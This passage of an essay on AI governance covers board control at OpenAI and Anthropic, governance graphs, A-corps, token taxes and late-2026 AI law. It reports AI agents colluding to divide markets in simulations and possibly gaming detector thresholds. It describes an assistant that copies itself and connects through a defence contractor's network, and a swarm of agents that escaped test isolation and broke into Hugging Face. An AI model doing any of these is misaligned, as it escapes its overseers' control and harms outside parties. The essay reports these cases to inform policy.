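OpenAI later gave up part of its old structure when, in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and removed the caps on investors' returns. But the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove every director of the business. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model passes the company's own safety tests. California's attorney general secured these powers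 in a written agreement. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers them stronger than those in earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that each of OpenAI's legal forms failed because the company needed so much capital. Both seem right, since the need for money led OpenAI to change its charter and an outside official with legal power limited the change.

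The Foundation has a financial interest in the company it oversees. It owns 26 per cent of the business, so a decision that lowered the company's value by $100 billion would cost the Foundation $26 billion that it could have given to good causes. According to a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, it also put all but one of its own directors on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, while Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's as a non-voting observer. By default the chief executive, or someone acting in his place, still decides whether a model is safe to release, so the committee has to intervene to stop a release.

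Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, divides control differently. A Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the majority of its directors, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) the company filed before selling shares to the public in November. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. The seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors.

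| Who | Power over Anthropic's board |
|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| The founders | Can elect the other three |
| A board committee and the employees | Can together block the trust's choice for one of its four seats |
| Other shareholders | Can vote on the founders' three seats, but the founders can outvote them |

The third row matters because the trust may not get its choice of director for one "designated" seat. The board's nominating committee can refuse that choice and put the matter to an employee vote, according to *Anthropic上市在即*, a report by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 (2026). It can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee. If the designated director sided with the founders' three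 directors, they would have four of the seven votes, and the trust could not easily replace the designated director. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The trust's independence also depends on who its members are. The founders helped to choose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors. In October 2026 they were the health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the security expert Richard Fontaine, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left in August to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, though nothing suggests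 that Cuéllar did it any favours. The trust has also been slow to use its main power. One of its directors resigned in May, and it had not filled the seat by October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

The public cannot sue to enforce Anthropic's duty to humanity either, because Delaware law allows only shareholders with a large enough stake to do so. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes experts who say the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure its public benefit. The duty still protects directors who want to be careful. If a buyer offered far more than the company was worth, an ordinary board might have to accept, while Anthropic's could refuse on the ground that the buyer would misuse its AI.

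The law scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry instead that unelected guardians have too much power. They found only one earlier company where such guardians could override investors, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and say that the experiment failed. OpenAI's board had enough power to cause a crisis in 2023 but too little to win it. In their view, the board nearly wiped out the company's investors and may also have made AI less safe. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, for example, they would have continued the same research outside the non-profit's control.

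So far, charters seem better at allowing caution than at enforcing it. Anthropic's founders could postpone a training run in 2026 without much fear of a shareholder revolt. We don't know whether the trust could impose a costly delay that the founders and staff opposed, and the only comparable attempt, at OpenAI, lasted four days.

### What the successes had in common

The rules that worked best dealt with harm that somebody could measure, and with people or organisations whom somebody could hold to account.

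| Case | What people measured | Who had to answer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | Tons leaving each chimney | Owners of about 3,200 generating units | $2,000 a ton |
| CFCs | Production and trade, later checked against the air | Governments | Loss of trade |
| Village pastures | Cows | Neighbours | Rising fines |
| Bank capital | Shareholders' money as a share of assets | Banks | Limits on dividends, or closure |
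| AI company charters | No agreed measure | Directors and trustees | Dismissal, if the staff accept it |

Penalties also had to be credible. A $2,000 fine was credible because an instrument had recorded the ton and the owner could pay. A board's power to dismiss a chief executive was much less credible once the staff had threatened to follow him.

Having time to adjust the rules also helped. Törbel had centuries. The sulphur market covered only the 263 dirtiest units for its first five years, and then nearly all units. The Montreal Protocol countries first agreed only to halve their use of CFCs, and moved to a complete ban once substitutes had proved practical. China's rule for halting trading was in force for only four days. A rule for a fast-moving market may therefore need to be tried on a small part of it first, because there may be no chance to correct a mistake once panic has begun.

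The usual objection to all such rules is regulatory capture, in which industries, as the economist George Stigler argued in 1971, often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Even the sulphur market shows signs of this. Congress encouraged power stations to install cleaning equipment instead of switching fuel, to protect producers of high-sulphur coal. It also gave utilities their permits free. A year's permits under the cap were worth about $2.4 billion at the 2004 price, though regulators expected customers to benefit through lower bills.

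The railways are a better example of Stigler's argument. A federal commission had set their freight rates for decades, and critics accused it of protecting carriers from competition. After Congress let railways set their own prices, the cost of hauling Wyoming and Montana coal to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. That coal is low in sulphur, so deregulation helped reduce the sulphur dioxide emissions that Congress later passed a law to cut.

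Capture is a reason to examine who gains from a rule, but a partly captured rule can still be worth having. Even if the utilities had kept the whole $2.4 billion, the public would have gained at least $59 billion a year. Economists could make that comparison because they had measured both the sulphur and its effect on health. Where nobody can measure the harm, an industry can weaken a rule and nobody can prove it.

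## How could markets and institutions be governed when AI acts in them?

Regulators restrained polluters and CFC makers because they could measure the harm, find somebody to pay for it and correct their own mistakes over several years. AI agents make all of this harder. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents, all in twenty minutes. Three months later FBI agents arrive, because the household has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can trace the agent that approved the connection.

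An employee who did this could be identified and fined, so the penalty would fall on the wrongdoer. But it is unclear whether the assistant and its copies count as one actor or eighteen, and switching one off achieves little if another carries on.

Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act.

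Slower enforcement needs larger fines to deter the same behavior. In the village with two petrol stations, each station gains €40 a day when both keep their prices high. If an inspector checks every day and has a one in four chance of noticing, a fine of more than €160 makes keeping prices high unprofitable. If the inspector comes once a month, with the same chance of noticing, each station has already gained €1,200, so the fine must be more than €4,800, which an agent that controls only €1,000 can't pay.

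### Governance graphs

One proposal is to make enforcement as fast as the agents. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) would place agents under a governance graph, which maps the standings an agent can have, such as "warned" or "fined", and the permitted moves between them. A public rulebook states what triggers each move and the penalty it carries. One program checks the agents' observable behavior for violations. Another applies only the penalties in the rulebook and records each one in a permanent log.

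Pierucci and colleagues use Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom's distinction between norms and rules. A norm tells someone what to do, and a rule adds a penalty for disobeying. An instruction not to collude is only a norm, which an agent may ignore when collusion is profitable. A governance graph adds penalties, so the agent has a reason to comply even if it doesn't care about the instruction, as long as the penalty outweighs the gain from colluding.

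Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. Two AI-run firms sold the same two products and chose how much of each to make in every round. In the earlier study they set out to replicate, one firm could make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and its rival's costs were reversed. Each product's price was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit the two firms made. The table shows what follows from these numbers.

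| | Output of the firm's cheaper product | Output of its dearer product | Price | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete | 47 | 27 | $63 | $1,444 |
| Each makes only its cheaper product | 60 | 0 | $70 | $1,800 |
| Both make less of everything | 35 | 25 | $70 | $1,550 |

When the firms divide the market, each gains $356 a round and customers pay about $7 more per unit. A firm could gain another $200 by also making 20 units of its rival's product, so the division lasts only if each firm expects the other to retaliate for doing so.

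The governance graph in the experiment had five standings.

| Standing | Consequence | Way back to active |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | Not needed |
| Warned | A public notice | The warning expires |
| Fined | Loss of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Better conduct, or a credit |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |
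| Credited | A short period of rehabilitation | The period ends |

Penalties rise one step at a time through three levels. A firm earns a credit after two rounds in which the market looks competitive again, and can spend it to lower its fine by one level. At a profit of $1,800, the fines are $630, $1,350 and $1,800. Dividing the market stops being profitable once the chance of a fine in each round is above 56 per cent at the lowest level, 26 per cent at the middle level or 20 per cent at the highest.

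Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in six pairings, three of which paired a model with itself. They ran 90 simulations with no rules, 90 with a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and 90 with the governance graph. They graded collusion by how much each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product.

| | Mild | Moderate | Strong | Severe |
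|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 11% | 18% | 21% | 50% |
| Written ban | 11% | 20% | 24% | 44% |
| Governance graph | 48% | 28% | 19% | 6% |

The written ban made little difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more under it than with no rules. The graph reduced collusion in all six pairings, but seldom through the threat of enforcement alone. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and only 9 of the 90 simulations involved no enforcement.

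The result may overstate how much customers would gain, because the grades measure how firms divide the market, not the price. The last row of the first table shows how firms could exploit this. If both firms make less of everything, the price is $70, as high as in a divided market. But their market shares are slightly more equal than under real competition, so the grade would be "no evidence" of collusion. The detector also looked for firms that changed output together or made suspiciously similar amounts, so it might catch this. Still, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Total profit was 16 per cent lower under the graph than with no rules. This is some evidence of more competition, though fines account for part of the fall.

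The simulated regulator also had unusual advantages. It saw every sale and had only two firms to watch, neither of which could leave for a market with weaker rules. In a real market, the firms covered by the rulebook would try to influence whoever wrote it.

### A registered company for AI agents

A fine works only if the party being fined has money to pay it. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a registered company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and its owners would have to disclose their identities.

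Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and the law would treat an action as the company's own if it carried the right signature. The AI manager could give other agents limited passes, such as one to inspect network settings without changing them or one to spend up to $100. Banks and shops would check a pass against a public register in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine. In the story about the home internet, investigators could trace the pass behind the connection to an A-corp and then to its owner.

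Most of this technology is already in everyday use, and Wyoming and Tennessee recognise some organisations that software governs. But a voluntary register would miss the agents that most need watching. A pedestrian cannot check an AI-driven car's credentials before it hits them, and a money launderer would not want to check an agent's credentials. Arbel and colleagues therefore think the law should eventually require agents to register before they deal with the public, and require businesses to check their registration.

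They also expect A-corps to solve the problem of counting agents. Money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so an AI manager has reason to give passes only to agents that share its aims. A-corps that choose agents badly will lose their assets and close. Those that survive should behave like single agents with stable goals and avoid fines, which take resources they need.

Nobody has tested this prediction, and it shows at most that surviving A-corps will be well organised. If breaking a rule earns more than the fine, the survivors will be those that break it, just as the bank's lending in the apple valley favoured careless growers. Closing an A-corp is also a weak punishment if its owner can run a copy of the same agent in a new one the next day, so registration must not be too cheap.

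A-corps might also shield their owners, because Arbel and colleagues would give those owners limited liability. Suppose an owner puts $50,000 into an A-corp whose agent has a 95 per cent chance of earning $20,000 in a year and a 5 per cent chance of causing $2 million of damage. The owner can lose only the $50,000, so, as with the limited company that risked only its shareholders' $10 million, the owner can expect to come out ahead even though other people would bear nearly all of the $100,000 of expected damage.

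Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay personally if they put too little money into a company, mix its money with their own or use it for fraud. They also argue that it is pointless to punish an owner who could not have prevented the harm. But an owner who can't control a dangerous agent can still choose not to use it, and is more likely to do so if they would have to pay for the damage.

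Arbel and colleagues would accept wider liability if experience showed it was needed. A safer start would be to require insurance that covers the damage an agent could plausibly do. An insurer would charge about $100,000 a year to cover this agent, so nobody would run it to earn $20,000.

Insurance can't fully cover a catastrophe whose damages exceed the insurer's assets. A-corps would also let AI agents accumulate wealth, which could hasten people's gradual disempowerment. Arbel and colleagues answer that the profits of automation will go somewhere in any case, and that governments can see, tax and confiscate an A-corp's assets. The second point holds only while governments remain willing and able to use those powers.

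### Taxes on AI use

AI developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. *Position* proposes that developers pay a percentage of those charges in tax. The customer's country would collect the tax, so developers could not avoid it by moving their data centres, and countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. Developers with revenue below a set threshold would be exempt.

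A developer could pay less by reporting fewer tokens than its model used. To prevent this, *Position* gives the job of checking to the cloud company whose computers run the model, in three stages:

1. The cloud company tries to verify the number of tokens from outside, without access to the model's inner workings.
2. If that fails, officials charge for the average number of tokens that a model of that type uses. Norway has taxed oil companies in a similar way.
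3. If that fails too, outside auditors inspect how the model produces its text.

*Position* concedes that researchers have not yet solved the problems in the first two stages, so for now governments would have to rely on the third, which developers would resist most because it exposes their trade secrets.

A customer could also escape the tax by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Suppose this costs a company $1.05 million a year, while buying the same service costs $1 million. A 10 per cent tax raises the price of the service to $1.1 million, so the company switches and nobody pays the tax. *Position* suggests tracking advanced chips through an international register, which would be much harder than taxing bills.

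The token tax would also miss much of the automation meant to justify it. To avoid discouraging investment, it exempts AI services sold between businesses. An insurer that replaced a hundred clerks with AI might therefore pay no token tax, although the government would lose the tax on their salaries.

A percentage tax also raises less when prices fall. If competition halves the price of a token, a 10 per cent tax raises half as much for the same work. *Position* prefers taxing tokens to taxing computing operations because of a similar problem: a more efficient model would do the same work with fewer operations and be taxed less. A fixed charge per token would not fall with the price, though developers could respond by fitting more text into each token.

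A token tax wouldn't give one large developer an advantage over another, but it also wouldn't make any of them more careful, because it taxes a token that helps two firms collude at the same rate as one that helps a child with homework. Its main use is to raise money. Amodei suggests that taxes on AI companies or higher taxes on capital gains could pay for long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. A small country that taxed AI alone might face retaliation, since the United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. *Position* therefore recommends that groups of countries act together.

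### Paying firms for how their customers fare

A tax leaves a firm's basic aim unchanged. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing what institutions reward. For example, a person may join a social network to make closer friends. The network's software measures how much they use it, its managers count daily users, and its investors track quarterly revenue. An AI system that raises all these numbers serves the company well, even if the person spends every evening scrolling alone.

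Edelman and colleagues argue that institutions and AI systems must be jointly aligned with people's values. They call for "thick" models of value, which record why people want something and how it fits into their lives, so that a system can distinguish friendship from compulsion. Records of clicks can't distinguish the two, because people click for both reasons.

Such models can be used in market intermediaries, businesses that stand between customers and sellers and are paid according to how well their customers fare. For example, an intermediary might earn $100 for each customer who reports closer friendships after a year, and nothing for the time customers spend online.

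It is hard to know how customers would have done without the intermediary. Suppose it has 1,000 customers and is paid $100 for each one who reports closer friendships. If 600 do, but 550 would have done so without its help, it collects $60,000 for 50 real improvements, or $1,200 each. The easiest way for it to earn more is to recruit people who have just moved to a new town, since most of them will make friends anyway.

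Comparing customers with a randomly chosen group who had to wait for the service would expose this, but somebody would have to pay for it. The intermediary might also influence the answers. Wells Fargo staff changed customers' contact details to stop them answering satisfaction surveys, and an AI system that talked to its customers every day could find subtler ways to influence the results.

Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". Intermediaries would be easiest to try where the result is hard to fake, such as a job that lasts a year. They would have to compete with free services that profit from their users' attention.

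### Organisation that nobody planned

Even well-designed rules can produce behaviour their designers did not foresee. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) argues that formal rules can lead agents to organise in unplanned ways, and opens with OpenAI's runaway swarm. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents were taking security tests that should have kept them apart. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 took part in a break-in at another AI company, Hugging Face, to learn how the tests worked.

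Drawing partly on Ostrom, Törnberg proposes seven principles for designing institutions for AI agents and applies them to scientific research. One principle is that agents should contribute to the shared resources they benefit from. A journal for AI agents that do research might therefore require them to review other papers before submitting their own. But two operators could have their agents exchange quick, favourable reviews. If the journal had other agents review the reviews, the operators could trade favourable assessments at that stage too.

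Another principle is that authority should be open to challenge, which requires a public record of decisions. Törnberg warns that this openness may also help agents coordinate. This could be a problem for governance graphs. The two petrol stations could keep prices high because each could immediately see what the other charged. Similarly, a public notice that a rival has been fined might help colluding firms work out who is keeping to their arrangement.

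The argument rests on theories of human organisations and one incident, so it establishes that the risk exists but not how often it occurs. Törnberg proposes measuring the risk by placing identical groups of agents under different rules, then comparing what they achieve and whether they stay within the limits people set. Researchers could run this experiment because they can copy agents, which they can't do with human societies. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers that applies several of the principles, and so has a stake in the idea.

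### The law in December 2026

Governments have paid more attention to the companies that build AI than to the markets where it acts. Akul Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the floor of the US House of Representatives by mid-September.

Two Republicans introduced a bill called the FRONTIER Act in July, with bipartisan support. It would have placed heavier duties on larger developers, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It also aimed to replace differing state rules with one national standard.

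By early December Congress had three major AI proposals, including a revised FRONTIER Act from the Democrat Lori Trahan. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. All would leave stronger state laws in force, but they differ in how much else they would require.

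| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

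Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. If AI kept improving at the pace METR measured, it would by then be able to complete tasks 32 times as long.

Amodei also recommends requiring approval before release, much as governments do for aircraft. In his version, outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Either a government agency or licensed private firms could do the testing. Private firms could expand faster than an agency, but if developers chose their own testers, a firm that passed 95 per cent of models would win business from one that passed 80 per cent. The government could prevent this by assigning a tester to each model.

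Since August the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's AI rules by evaluating general-purpose models, restricting their sale and fining their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion. That would not deter the company if it stood to gain €5 billion by releasing a risky model early, but losing its European customers might.

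Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after the companies' agents broke out of tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such tests because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could not regulate the experiment in which a model escaped, even though it could regulate the same model once it was on sale.

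Britain is seeking an international agreement first. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The plan consists of principles and has nothing like the trade bans that made it costly for countries to stay out of the Montreal Protocol.

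### Which measures would change the whole market?

A rule that binds only one firm, such as a company charter, leaves its rivals free to be less careful, which puts that firm at a disadvantage. Placing the same burden on every firm removes much of this disadvantage.

| Measure | Who would have to comply | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Governance graph | All agents in a market that requires it | Trade that moves elsewhere |
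| Compulsory A-corps | Anyone whose agents deal with the public | Damage beyond the A-corp's assets or insurance |
| Token tax | Large sellers of AI services | Self-hosted models |
| Intermediaries paid by results | Firms that choose this model | Everyone else |
| Approval before release | Developers releasing advanced models in the United States | Use inside the company before release |
| Limits on capability growth | Developers within reach of American law | Foreign rivals |
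| EU fines and restrictions on sale | Developers that sell in the EU | Possibly research |
| Manchester Compact | Governments that sign | Governments that do not |

A limit on capability growth would act most directly on the race between AI companies, and if set by law, it would not need an antitrust exemption. Requiring approval before release would affect the race less, because a company could still use an unapproved model to build the next one. Liability would apply to every developer, but only up to what each could pay.

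The investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI would bind only those two companies at first. Their rivals may become more careful if they expect to be investigated next, so the effect on the market will depend on whether the Commission is consistent.

None of these laws deals directly with what agents do to one another once they are in use. Tests of a single model can miss tacit collusion, and competition law may not cover it. A governance graph could fill this gap in markets that already have an operator. A stock exchange or an online marketplace sees every trade on its own system, can exclude anyone who breaks its rules, and could try the graph on a few products first. But an operator that earns a commission on each sale gains when prices are high, so a regulator would have to check the operator too.
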